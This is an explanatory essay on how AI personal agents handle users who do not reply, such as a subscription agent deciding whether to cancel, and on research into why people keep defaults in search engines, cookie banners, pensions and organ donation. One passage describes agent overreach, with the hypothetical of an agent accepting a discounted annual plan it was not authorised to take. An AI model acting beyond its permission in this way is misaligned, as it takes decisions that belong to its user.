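# Default actions taken when users stay passive, and who is responsible for them

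## What an agent does when the user says nothing

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks through other software, such as reading mail, filling in forms or making payments. Some of these tasks require a decision that is the user's to make, and often the user doesn't make it. An agent that has asked a question and received no answer must still act, wait, ask again or drop the matter. Its *default action* is what it does if the user gives no instruction. Programmers use "default" for the value a program uses when nobody supplies another, and economists use it for the option people get if they don't choose. A *passive user* is anyone who doesn't respond, for whatever reason.

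Suppose a personal agent can read its user's inbox and card statements. On Monday it finds a video subscription that will renew on Thursday and that nobody in the household has opened for months. The agent can cancel it, but messages the user to ask whether it should, and has no reply by Thursday evening. Products close to this already exist. The finance app Rocket Money has an agent named Rowan that texts customers when it spots a way to save and then acts on it, according to PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026). PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) describes agents that turn forgotten subscriptions into "one-word cancellations", though these still require the user to reply.

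An agent that waits for the user's answer lets a subscription renew even though it does nothing, because the merchant's default is to charge the card again unless the customer objects. American regulators call this kind of offer a "negative option", meaning that the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to pay. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, covers these offers in its consumer guide, *Getting In and Out of Free Trials, Auto-Renewals, and Negative Option Subscriptions* (2021).

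Card replacements show how much the merchant's default matters. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used records from a large payment card network to study months in which customers received a new card, for example because the old one had expired. A new card leaves the service unchanged, but the subscription then continues only if the customer takes a step to renew it. Cancellation rates for the ten services studied were much higher in those months. The economists estimate that obstacles to cancelling roughly double what sellers earn, on average, from a given set of initial subscribers, though that figure depends on simplified models of why people fail to cancel.

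The outcome of waiting isn't neutral, even though it leaves the user where they would have been with no agent. That baseline is reasonable, and it may well matter for who is responsible for the charge. But the user connected the card statements so that something would catch charges like this one, and the baseline is itself a setting that the merchant chose and profits from. Cancelling can also hurt the user, who may lose an old price that the merchant no longer offers, or may have been planning to watch something that weekend.

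Several parties shape what happens on Thursday. The *developer* builds the model or the agent. The *deployer* offers or configures it, as a bank does when it puts an agent in its app and sets how long the agent waits for a reply. One company can be both developer and deployer. The *user* is the person the agent acts for. The merchant is a separate party whose renewal rule determines the outcome whenever the agent doesn't act.

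### Five designs

A designer can deal with a silent user in at least five ways.

| Design | How it works | What silence produces | The subscription on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-first | The agent acts only after the user approves | No action | The merchant renews it |
| Act-unless-stopped | The agent gives notice, then acts unless the user objects | The action | The agent cancels it |
| Active choice | Nothing proceeds until the user picks an option | A halt | The agent stands still and the merchant renews it |
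| Standing rule set in advance | The user or an organisation decides beforehand what the agent may do | Whatever the rule prescribes | The agent cancels it if the rule covers unused subscriptions |
| Automated check in place of the user | A second program reviews the proposed action and passes or blocks it | Whatever the check returns | The agent cancels it if the check passes the cancellation |

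Ask-first depends on the *approval prompt*, a request that the user allow or refuse one proposed action. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats an example from the launch of Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. One early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His Dot found the omission, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. If he had never looked at the prompt, the invoice would not have been sent and he would have stayed unpaid. This drawback of ask-first is easy to miss because nothing visibly goes wrong.

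Under act-unless-stopped, the user has an *objection window*, the time between notice of an action and the moment it takes effect. Three days is a fairly generous window for a video subscription, but it would be useless to someone out of contact on a two-week trek. A window protects the user only if the notice arrives, the user understands it, and the objection reaches the agent before the action takes effect.

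These terms overlap with an older pair, *opt-in* and *opt-out*. An opt-in arrangement excludes people unless they say otherwise, and an opt-out arrangement includes them. Ask-first is in effect an opt-in for a single action, while act-unless-stopped is an opt-out. Defaults can also be nested. The merchant's renewal is an opt-out, so if an agent asks first about cancelling and the user doesn't answer, the renewal goes ahead. The agent itself may also be opt-out. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that business teams can try Dots at no extra cost until January 13, when OpenAI will turn them on by default.

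Requiring an active choice ensures that nobody ends up with an outcome they didn't pick, if the party asking the question also controls the deadline. An employer can hold a new worker's paperwork until the worker ticks either "join the pension plan" or "don't join". The subscription agent doesn't control the merchant's renewal date. It can refuse to do any other work until the user chooses between keeping and cancelling, but if the user stays silent, the subscription still renews on Thursday, as it would under ask-first, and the agent's other work stops as well.

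A standing rule lets the user decide in advance, while they are paying attention. SiliconANGLE reported that organisations can authorise in advance which sensitive actions ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office jobs, may take. The rule may then be written by an administrator rather than the user whose work it governs. Rules can also apply to cases that the people who wrote them didn't foresee. A sensible-sounding rule such as "Cancel anything unused for three months" could cancel a sports channel that the user watches for one tournament a year. Where no rule applies, the agent needs another way to handle the user's silence.

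The automated check relies on a second program instead of the user. This program can compare the proposed cancellation with the user's earlier instructions, or catch an attempt to close the wrong account, but it can't detect a wish that the user never wrote down. It mainly guards against *overreach*, which is when an agent does more than the user asked for or authorised. For example, an agent overreaches if it has permission to cancel unused subscriptions but also accepts the merchant's offer of a discounted annual plan. Acting on silence isn't overreach in itself if the user agreed beforehand that the agent would act unless stopped.

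The number of people affected by the choice of design can be calculated fairly exactly. The *default effect* is the rise in an option's share of outcomes that results from making it the default. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people use the subscription agent. Sixty would stay silent under either ask-first or act-unless-stopped. Of the other forty, twenty make sure the agent cancels and twenty make sure it doesn't, whichever design they face. Ask-first then ends 20 subscriptions and act-unless-stopped ends 80. The default effect is 60 percentage points, which is the share of users who stay silent either way. In general, if *c* is the share who get a cancellation under both designs and *s* is the share who stay silent under both, the two designs end *c* and *c* + *s* of the subscriptions, so the difference is always *s*. People who speak up when the default goes against them add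 nothing to the effect, even if they keep quiet when it suits them.

### Four kinds of passive user

Those sixty people are silent for different reasons. Some are *absent*, meaning the message never reached them, perhaps because they are in hospital or no longer read the address the agent wrote to. Their silence tells us nothing about what they want. Others are *inattentive*, meaning they swiped the message away among thirty other notifications without taking it in. We can infer at most that the preview on their lock screen didn't seem urgent to them.

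An *undecided* user has read the message but hasn't made a choice, perhaps because a partner sometimes uses the service and the user means to ask them. This user would object to a cancellation today and might also resent paying for another period, so they would want the agent to get them more time if possible. A *content* user has read the message, understood what will follow, and is happy to let it happen.

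Silence is an answer only when the user is silent because they are content with the default, and what it means depends on the design. Such a user is choosing to keep the subscription under ask-first and to cancel it under act-unless-stopped. But if the agent asks "Shall I cancel this?" without saying what it will do if it gets no reply, the user can't be content with the default, because they don't know what it is.

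Each kind of passivity also calls for a different response from the agent. A second message, or a text instead of an email, may reach users who are absent or inattentive. It does little for undecided users, who need facts, such as whether they could rejoin later at the same price, and it will annoy users who are content. But the agent starts with the same evidence in all four cases, an unanswered message. A read receipt makes absence unlikely, and other mail sent by the user throughout the afternoon is also evidence against it, but neither shows whether the user is thinking it over, glanced at the message and forgot, or is content.

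For subscriptions, at least, the evidence suggests that most silent users are not content. In *Discussion*, a set of slides commenting on the card-replacement study, Strulov-Shlain interprets its results as showing that many subscribers, probably most, would not sign up again if their subscription suddenly ended. The slides distinguish between inertia that occurs because taking action requires time or effort and inertia that occurs because people aren't paying attention. Einav and colleagues also model inattention and switching costs separately.

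The effort of switching deters some people who don't quite fit the four kinds. They know about the charge and want it gone, but can't face the cancellation process. A subscription agent should help them a great deal, since replying "yes" takes a second or two. It helps much less with inattention, because people can overlook the agent's message too. Once an agent has made replying easy, a larger proportion of those who stay silent are therefore likely to be people who never took the question in.

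### Levels of automation

Engineers distinguished between systems that ask before acting and systems that act unless stopped decades before subscription agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how people could remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms for jobs such as searching underwater and recovering objects. Fully autonomous robots for such work were not available, and the paper recommended adding modest computer assistance while people kept the higher-level planning and decisions. It set out a scale of ten levels of automation to describe how a task could be divided between a person and a computer.

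At level 1 the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not perform. At level 5 the computer carries out the action it selected if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action. From level 7 upward the computer does the job without waiting for the human, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the human afterwards. In the version Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000, the human at level 6 has only a restricted time to veto the action before the computer executes it.

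At level 5 of the ten-level scale, the computer asks before acting, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator stops it. If the operator always answers in time, the two levels give identical results, since the actions the operator wants go ahead and the others don't. If the operator is silent, the computer does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. The scale makes this change look small because it ranks levels by how much of the job the computer does.

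Sheridan and Verplank were also writing about operators, people whose job is to attend to the machine. The user of a personal agent has no such job, and is even less likely to be paying attention when the agent is always on. OpenAI presented its Dots agents on September 29, 2026, for tasks such as scheduling, travel and budgeting (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Dots keep working across connected apps when the user isn't chatting with them (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Unlike a chatbot that only responds to someone who has just typed a question, an agent that starts work on its own will often need a decision while its user is asleep, in a meeting or thinking about something else.

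## Why people leave default settings unchanged

People leave defaults alone even when they are at the keyboard and free to change them. Economists and psychologists have proposed at least five causes, which differ in what they imply about the person's wishes. Someone who never noticed a setting may strongly dislike it, while someone who noticed it but couldn't be bothered to change it probably doesn't care much. Software settings are well suited to telling these causes apart because researchers can change a setting, make it easy to change back, or force people to choose, and then record how people respond.

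### Five proposed causes

The simplest cause is the time and trouble of changing a setting, which economists call a *switching cost*. People sensibly leave a setting alone when changing it isn't worth the effort. If effort explains the default effect, letting people change the setting with a single click should remove most of it. Forcing everyone to choose should remove the rest, because keeping the default then takes as much effort as changing it. Effort also shouldn't stop people who have a lot at stake, since someone who might not spend two minutes to save fifty cents would still do so to save fifty dollars.

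Procrastination can keep people from changing a default even when they have a lot at stake. They intend to change it, but spending two minutes on it today feels worse than spending two minutes tomorrow, and tomorrow they feel the same way. People can therefore put off a valuable change for years to avoid a small effort. Simplifying the procedure helps only if the task becomes so trivial that nobody is tempted to delay it. A deadline or a forced choice should work much better, because people can't keep postponing the decision.

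Inattentive people don't weigh the cost of switching because they never think about the decision. Making it easier to switch therefore doesn't help them, but requiring them to choose reveals what they want. Some economists have proposed a milder version of this explanation, *rational inattention*, in which people save their attention for decisions that matter to them. If this is right, the people who keep a bad default should mostly be those who lose little by it.

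A default can also make an option more attractive. People may read it as advice from whoever set it, which *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) calls "endorsement". Someone who takes the default as advice will keep it however easy it is to switch. Requiring people to choose removes the advice, as long as no option is marked as recommended. The effect should depend on trust, and the paper cites a study by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever set them.

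Finally, the default can serve as a reference point, so that people judge the alternatives by what they would gain or lose relative to it. Losses tend to matter more to them than gains. A driver whose car insurance includes legal cover may see dropping it as a loss, even though they might never have paid to add it. Making it easier to switch doesn't remove this feeling, and neither does requiring people to choose if they already have one of the options and know it.

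Whether people keep a default because of effort, procrastination or inattention, they should pick what they prefer when forced to choose. A forced choice alone therefore can't distinguish these three causes. Researchers also need to change the default for one group to an option that most of its members don't want.

### Moving Google users to Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied the web searches of American desktop users. Google's Chrome browser uses Google as its default search engine and Microsoft's Edge uses Bing, but anyone on a computer can change this in the settings for free. In March and April 2024, the team recruited participants from Prolific, an online survey panel, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's criteria and kept the extension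 for two months. About 96 percent of them used Google, and the team randomly divided these Google users into four groups.

| Group of Google users | What the team did | Bing's share of the group's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | About 1% throughout |
| Active Choice | Asked which engine they wanted as their default and guided them through setting it | 1.9%, up from 0.7% |
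| Default Change | Offered them $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone | 73% during the two days, 50% after a week, about 40% from the fourth week |
| Switch Bonus | Offered them $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then had them choose a default without payment | 60% during the two weeks, 22% at the end of the study |

The shares for Default Change and Switch Bonus include people who turned the money down.

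Requiring people to choose a search engine barely increased Bing's use. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in the Active Choice group switched, so effort and inattention can't have been keeping many would-be Bing users on Google. These forces could still be strong, because inattention makes little difference when the default is what people would have picked anyway, as the team explains in a summary for ProMarket. Among the few participants who started on Bing, where the default evidently suited people less well, 14 percent switched to Google when they had to choose.

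Bing was a poor default for the Default Change group, whose members were also Google users. After two days they could switch back whenever they liked, but a month later about 40 percent of their searches were still on Bing. Some of them had come to like it, but that can't be the whole explanation. People in the Switch Bonus group used Bing for longer and then had to choose, and only 22 percent of their searches stayed there. Much of the 18-percentage-point gap probably comes from people who would have returned to Google if they had been asked to choose.

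The payments make it unlikely that effort explains the gap. An offer of just $1 for two weeks raised Bing's share to 31 percent, so many Google users must have been close to indifferent. If switching took even a little effort, some of them would have slightly preferred Bing but not bothered to switch, and they would have switched when the Active Choice group went through the settings. Hardly any did. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the results and estimate a switching cost of 0.4 cents per two-week period. The median Chrome user in the model would want $3.20 to use Bing for those two weeks, so a fraction of a cent can't be what keeps such a person from going back to Google.

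In the model, the gap is instead due to inattention. An estimated 34 percent of users never consider the choice, with a confidence interval from 20 to 41 percent. Each of the others has an 82 percent chance of considering it in any two weeks. Rational inattention fits the results poorly, because people with a strong preference for Google should have noticed that they were on Bing and left. The gap between the Default Change and Switch Bonus groups would then have been small, but it was large.

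I̶n̶attention may be too narrow a word for this, however.

 

Browsing records look the same for someone who keeps meaning to switch back and someone who has stopped noticing the search engine. In the exit survey, 42 percent of those who had stayed on Bing after the two-day switch said they forgot to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38 percent said they preferred Bing. The 42 percent probably includes some procrastinators. These participants had just followed a guide to the settings page, so they knew how to switch back. Effort could matter more for people whose default was changed for them, and Allcott and colleagues note that switching may be harder on phones.

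Reference points may also matter. People in the Switch Bonus group were already using Bing when they had to choose, and attachment to it may have helped keep them there. Of those who chose to stay, 57 percent said they had got used to it. But Bing users who spent two weeks on Google were no more likely to choose Google afterwards than Bing users who chose straight away (16 against 18 percent of searches). If people simply prefer whatever they are using, two weeks on Google should have raised that figure. This evidence is weak, since each of these groups had only about thirty people.

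The experiment also revealed a sixth cause, which is that people who stay with a default don't learn what the alternative is like. Two thirds of those who chose to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. This lowered ratings of Bing's links by slightly more than normal use raised them, so Google users seem to have expected Bing to be almost as bad as it is with its results reversed. Forcing people to choose doesn't correct this mistake, because they choose with the same wrong expectations.

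The reason people keep a default affects which remedies would work. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's market share by 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points but cost consumers $73 each per year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay on Bing. Starting everyone on Bing and showing a choice screen later would reduce Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before.

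Results outside the experiment are broadly similar, though the design of the choice matters. According to ProMarket, choice screens in the European Union reduced Google's share by less than two percentage points. In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo compare remedies for Android phones in Europe, Russia and Turkey, and find that how much Google's share of mobile searches fell depended on how regulators designed the remedies.

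An experiment with more conditions could help to explain such differences. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes fifteen conditions, six on desktop computers and nine on iPhones. Some iPhone users must pick from a list of five search engines, and the researchers vary whether Google appears last or not at all. Others run a small program that makes DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, their default, so they don't need to find the setting themselves. This is closer to how defaults usually change, and should make it easier to see whether the effort of switching back matters for people who were never shown how to do it. A second phase, after a delay, tests whether any changes last. The paper gives no results because the researchers were still collecting data when they wrote it.

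### Closing the cookie banner

People easily forget a search setting because it is out of sight, but many also make no choice when a website uses a hard-to-miss cookie banner to ask whether it may track them. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied 563 American Chrome users whose browsers displayed the researchers' own banners. Participants first visited twenty assigned websites, then browsed as usual for a week. The researchers randomly varied the banner's design, and their software passed each choice on to the website when possible.

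When cookie banners showed all the options, participants accepted all cookies 65 percent of the time on the assigned sites and 61 percent of the time in ordinary browsing. They closed the banner without choosing 8 percent of the time on the assigned sites and 22 percent of the time in ordinary browsing, while outright rejections fell from 24 to 14 percent. People probably paid less attention to the banners when they were browsing for their own purposes.

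Closing the banner leaves the website's own default in place, which in the United States usually means the site collects cookies. Yet 52.2 percent of participants believed that closing it meant rejecting cookies, while only 21.7 percent believed it meant accepting them and the rest were unsure. Many of those who closed the banner in ordinary browsing thought they were rejecting cookies, but most websites would have collected them anyway. When Farronato and colleagues counted each closure by what the person thought it did, the share who wanted to reject was 30 percent in both phases.

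Effort mattered much more here than in the search experiment. Moving "reject all" behind a settings button reduced rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites and by 9.4 points in ordinary browsing, although going through the settings took only about four extra seconds. Hiding "accept all" reduced acceptances by 43 points in ordinary browsing, and most of those people closed the banner instead. Visual hints about which option to pick had little influence, as changing the order or colour of the buttons changed acceptances by less than four points.

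These findings are compatible with the tiny switching cost for search engines. Changing a search engine takes about a minute and affects every search for months, whereas a cookie choice affects one website, and participants visited about 53 different sites a week. Four seconds is a lot of effort for such a small decision, particularly when users will have to choose again on the next site.

Farronato and colleagues also estimated how much users would gain from different banner arrangements. The table shows the gain in dollars per user per week compared with common American practice, where the banner hides the reject option and closing the banner counts as accepting. "Rejectors" are the 18 percent of users who, in the researchers' model, strongly dislike sharing data.

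| Arrangement | Average user | Rejectors |
|---|---|---|
| All options visible, closing means rejecting | $0.55 | $3.54 |
| All options visible, closing means accepting | $0.62 | $2.51 |
| The same, and users know that closing means accepting | $0.86 | $3.23 |
| One choice in the browser that covers every site | $4.60 | $7.66 |

Once all the options are visible, what closing the banner does matters little to the average user, and not having to answer dozens of banners matters far more. The large gain from a single browser setting comes mostly from saved time, which the researchers value using participants' incomes. The gain also depends on the assumption that nobody dismisses the browser's question as they dismiss the banners, which seems optimistic. The paper's description of its model swaps the share of people who thought closing meant accepting with the share who thought it meant rejecting.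 This may be a slip in the text, but if the calculation contains the same error, the dollar figures would need correcting. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a later version of the paper, adds a survey in which separate American and European samples expressed similar attitudes to privacy and banner design.

### How large is the default effect?

Beyond search and cookies, Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results on choices ranging from consumer purchases to retirement saving, with 73,675 participants in total. Each set compared an opt-out default with an opt-in one. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in studies of yes-or-no choices.

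Results varied widely around that average. Defaults had a positive effect in 46 of the 58 results, no statistically significant effect in ten, and the opposite of the intended effect in two. Almost all of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Effects tended to be larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices.

The researchers also had two trained coders rate how much each study's default worked through advice, ease or a reference point. Defaults that seemed to convey advice or represent the status quo had larger effects, but ease made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against effort as a cause, because the coders judged from descriptions of the studies, and few of the studies had varied how hard it was to switch. The cookie experiment did vary this, and the effect was large.

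Time to think may matter too. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence on people who had to decide quickly. When people had more time, the default's advantage was trivial or absent. This suggests that at least some default effects occur because people haven't thought about the decision, and would disappear if they did.

A dispute over nudges has since raised doubts about averages like these. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, and defaults are one kind. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues estimated the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Publication bias inflates averages because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Correcting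 for it reduced the estimate to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence for any average effect was inconclusive.

Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to both averages. The data included a study in which diners ate more pasta because the cafeteria served larger portions, and another in which a restaurant menu listed its vegetarian dishes separately. They argue that an average of such different things doesn't predict what any particular nudge will do. They also think that defaults clearly have large effects, and that researchers may not publish results everyone expects, which would bias the average downwards. Maier's group acknowledged in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the differences between studies were an important issue.

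The debate continues. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) applied a similar correction to 144 estimates of attempts to encourage greener behaviour without paying people. The average effect fell to zero. For the 11 estimates that concerned nudges, the effect fell from 0.35 to 0.17, with a range that reached zero. The overall result depends on the correction method, since one alternative left the evidence inconclusive.

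There are reasons to think a real effect remains for defaults specifically. When Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for publication bias, they found signs that large effects were missing from the literature, although they advise caution because the studies they analyzed varied so much. The search and cookie experiments don't depend on a corrected average, and both teams registered their plans in advance. But 27 percentage points is a poor forecast for any particular agent, so a designer who wants to know how many users will leave a setting alone will have to test that setting.

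### What a user's silence tells an agent

Suppose the subscription agent has asked about cancelling and received no reply. If the user is avoiding the effort of replying, and replying is easy, they probably don't care much either way. Silence is weaker evidence of indifference if the user has to log in and find a menu first, or if this is the agent's fortieth question of the week. A user who is procrastinating may care a great deal and intend to reply. They need to know the deadline, and a reminder shortly before the renewal will probably help more than one sent a week earlier.

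An agent can learn little from an inattentive user's silence, so it would do better to look at what similar users choose when they have to answer. Most Google users who said nothing were already using the search engine they wanted, but many of those who said nothing after moving to Bing were not. A low rate of complaints would have suggested that both groups were satisfied.

A user who takes the default as advice has agreed to it, but only because they trust whoever set it, so their silence isn't independent evidence that the default is good. If the agent doesn't state its default, the user may assume the opposite, as most people did with the cookie banners. Some users have never seen how the agent performs under another setting, so someone whose agent has always asked first may keep it that way without knowing whether they would like it to act unless stopped.

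A user's silence is hardest to interpret when the default serves as their reference point. The same user might be content to keep a subscription if the agent asks before canceling it, and equally content to lose it if the agent cancels unless told not to. Both preferences would be sincere, so we can't tell from the user's silence which default the designer should have chosen.

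## How pension and organ donation defaults affect final outcomes

Researchers can compare defaults by studying what happens to people after a default takes effect, since people's silence can't show which default is better. They have done this most thoroughly for workplace pensions and organ donation. In both cases, changing the default greatly alters the *recorded choice*, which is what a pension plan's records or a donor register list a person as having accepted. It has generally had much less effect on the *final outcome* the default was meant to bring about, such as more money in old age or more transplants, because a lot happens between the recorded choice and that outcome.

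### From joining a pension plan to having savings

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account funded by a share of each employee's pay and often by matching money from the employer. Employees traditionally had to sign up for it. Under *automatic enrolment*, the employer deducts a set percentage of pay unless the employee opts out. In an influential 2001 study of one large company, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that automatic enrolment raised participation from 37 to 86 percent among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) report these figures in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a review of their own research, and add that nearly two thirds of the automatically enrolled employees had kept every default setting.

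The gap in pension participation between employees who are enrolled automatically and those who have to sign up narrows as the second group signs up. At some large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months, but by only 31 to 34 points after three years. Participation rates also don't measure how much people save. Someone who pays in 2 percent of their salary for five months and then withdraws it all counts as a participant, just like someone who pays in 10 percent for thirty years.

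Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured the savings themselves in *Smaller than We Thought?*, a study of nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The new rules applied only to new employees, so they could compare 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

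They converted each person's record into a single number. Measured in years of salary, the balance in month *t* is

*b*ₜ = 1.05^(1/12) × *b*ₜ₋₁ + *c*ₜ(1 + *m*ₜ*v*)/12

where *c* is the share of pay the employee contributes, *m* is the employer's match as a share of that contribution, and *v* is the share of the match that the employee gets to keep on leaving. The 1.05 stands for an assumed return of 5 percent a year. The team then subtracted the cash that people typically withdraw, and worked out what constant contribution rate, with no match and no withdrawals, would have left the person with the same balance. An employee who pays in 3 percent for a year and then takes all the money out has a rate of zero, the same as one who never joined.

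The new policies seem to raise saving by an average of 2.6 percentage points of income across the nine firms, judging from the first year alone and assuming that 85 percent of employees accept automatic increases. The estimate fell to 0.6 points once the team counted all later behaviour. The review by Beshears and colleagues gives the steps for the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone.

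| What the estimate takes into account | Rise in saving, in percentage points of income |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year | 2.2 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8 |
| The same, less employer money that people forfeit by leaving early | 1.5 |
| The same, less cash that people withdraw | 0.6 |

The effect shrinks from 2.2 to 1.8 points because the employees who had to sign up caught up with the others. At one firm, the gap in total contributions fell from 2.3 to 0.6 percent of income within the first year. Automatic enrolment there seems to have kept some people at the default of 5 percent when they would otherwise have chosen more. Employees were also less passive than economists had assumed. At the firms with automatic enrolment alone, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

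Automatic increases disappointed for a different reason: many employees declined them. These schemes raise an employee's contribution by 1 percent of income each year, up to a cap, unless the employee declines. In a larger sample of 21 firms, 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. The older figure of 85 percent came from data that mostly ended before the first increase was due, so it counted employees who hadn't yet declined as accepting. Most of those who accepted would probably have raised their contributions anyway, because employees without automatic increases raised theirs almost as fast.

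The firms in the study may be unusual in this respect. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, acceptance was 63, 63 and 60 percent on the three dates. When Choi and colleagues substituted these rates, the effect rose from 0.2 to 0.9 points at firms that added automatic increases to existing automatic enrolment, and from 0.8 to 1.1 points at firms that introduced both together. Even these figures are on the high side, because they are calculated as if none of the additional increases would have happened otherwise.

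Job changes caused much of the remaining loss. Depending on the firm, between 43 and 90 percent of new employees left within five years. At one firm, a fifth had left by the fourth month, before automatic enrolment could affect them. Others left before they had earned the right to keep the employer's contributions. People who move to another firm with automatic increases start again at the lowest contribution rate.

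Leaving a job also gives people access to the money, and on average they took out 42 percent of it in cash. Balances below $1,000 were almost entirely cashed out. During the study period, the law let an employer close such an account and post the former employee a cheque unless they gave other instructions. An employee could therefore be enrolled and later cashed out without ever making a choice. Automatic enrolment produced more of these small balances, so the average share withdrawn was about 9 percentage points higher among people who joined after the policies began.

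These estimates depend on the strong assumption that people who leave go to an employer with the same kind of plan and behave the same way there. The sample of nine firms is also small. Some of the team's other simplifications probably make the effect look too large. For example, the team treats money moved to another retirement account as saved for good, though some of it will be withdrawn before retirement. Early withdrawals seem to be common. A company with records on more than two million savers found that 40 percent of departing workers cashed out their whole balance.

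An effect of 0.6 points is small compared with the jump in participation, but it's about a fifth of what earlier employees saved at the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment. Employers can achieve it cheaply. For someone between jobs, a withdrawal may also be the best use of the money. In *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, Munnell similarly argues that automatic features help, but by much less than the researchers originally thought.

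Employees may also borrow more when they are automatically enrolled, offsetting some of the extra saving. When the United Kingdom made automatic enrolment compulsory, it randomly assigned starting dates to employers with fewer than 30 staff, which let researchers isolate the effect of enrolment. According to the review by Beshears and colleagues, each month of automatic enrolment added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, so new debt offset about a fifth of the new saving. Employees also became more likely to have a mortgage and less likely to default on loans, which makes the effect on their overall finances hard to judge. An earlier study of civilian staff in the US Army found no significant rise in most kinds of debt, but it was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one in Britain.

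### A default that most people reject

A bad enough default has much less effect, even on the recorded choice. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, studied a British firm that enrolled new employees at 12 percent of pay, far above the usual 3 to 6 percent. The firm matched only contributions between 12 and 18 percent, so almost everyone would have been better off contributing less and keeping more of their salary, or contributing more and collecting the match. After a year, only 25 percent of employees were still at 12 percent. In earlier studies of plans with a 3 percent default, between 33 and 71 percent were still at the default after roughly the same time.

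The same employees were much more passive about their investments, and 66 percent kept the default fund throughout their first year. They may have known roughly how much they could afford to save but not how to invest it, or the default fund may have suited them. Those who stayed at the default 12 percent contribution earned about a third less than expected from the general relationship between pay and contributions. The researchers conclude that lower-paid employees found it harder to make an active choice, since the lower-paid employees who did choose tended to move further from the default than their better-paid colleagues. The firm had no earlier group of employees who had to sign up, so the study can't show how much the 12 percent default changed total saving.

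### From the donor register to the hospital

Organ donation has an even larger gap between the recorded choice and the final outcome. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, compared rates of consent to donation after death in eleven European countries. Rates in the four opt-in countries ranged from 4.25 percent in Denmark to 27.5 percent in the Netherlands, with an average of about 15 percent. Rates in the seven opt-out countries ranged from 85.9 to 99.98 percent, with an average of about 98 percent.

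Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to donate, 42 percent agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82 percent did, and when they had to choose without a default, 79 percent did. This suggests that a default of donating comes closer to what people want, at least when the decision is hypothetical.

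But the consent rate in an opt-out country is the share of people who haven't objected, including those who have never heard of the law. In *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, Healy (2008) praises Johnson and Goldstein's research on defaults but says that a popular account by the psychologist Dan Ariely presented their chart of consent rates in a misleading way. Johnson and Goldstein also compared donation rates across 17 European countries and found that they were 16 percent higher under opt-out, after adjusting for factors such as health care and education. The consent rate, by contrast, was more than six times as high under opt-out.

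Much of the difference in organ donation rates comes from what happens at the hospital. Many potential donors are patients whom doctors have declared brain dead. Staff must recognise that such a patient could donate, speak to the relatives, and arrange for surgeons to remove and transplant the organs in time. Donation depends on these steps whether or not the patient signed a register.

In most countries, relatives effectively decide whether a dead person's organs are donated. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, distinguish "soft" systems, in which staff consult the family and usually follow its decision, from "strict" systems, in which staff carry out the deceased's known wishes without asking the family. Austria has perhaps the strictest rule, since doctors can remove organs without consulting relatives unless the deceased had opted out. Most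 opt-out systems are soft, according to *Assessing the influence of affective attitudes, demography and blood donor status*, so doctors need the family's permission if someone dies without registering a decision.

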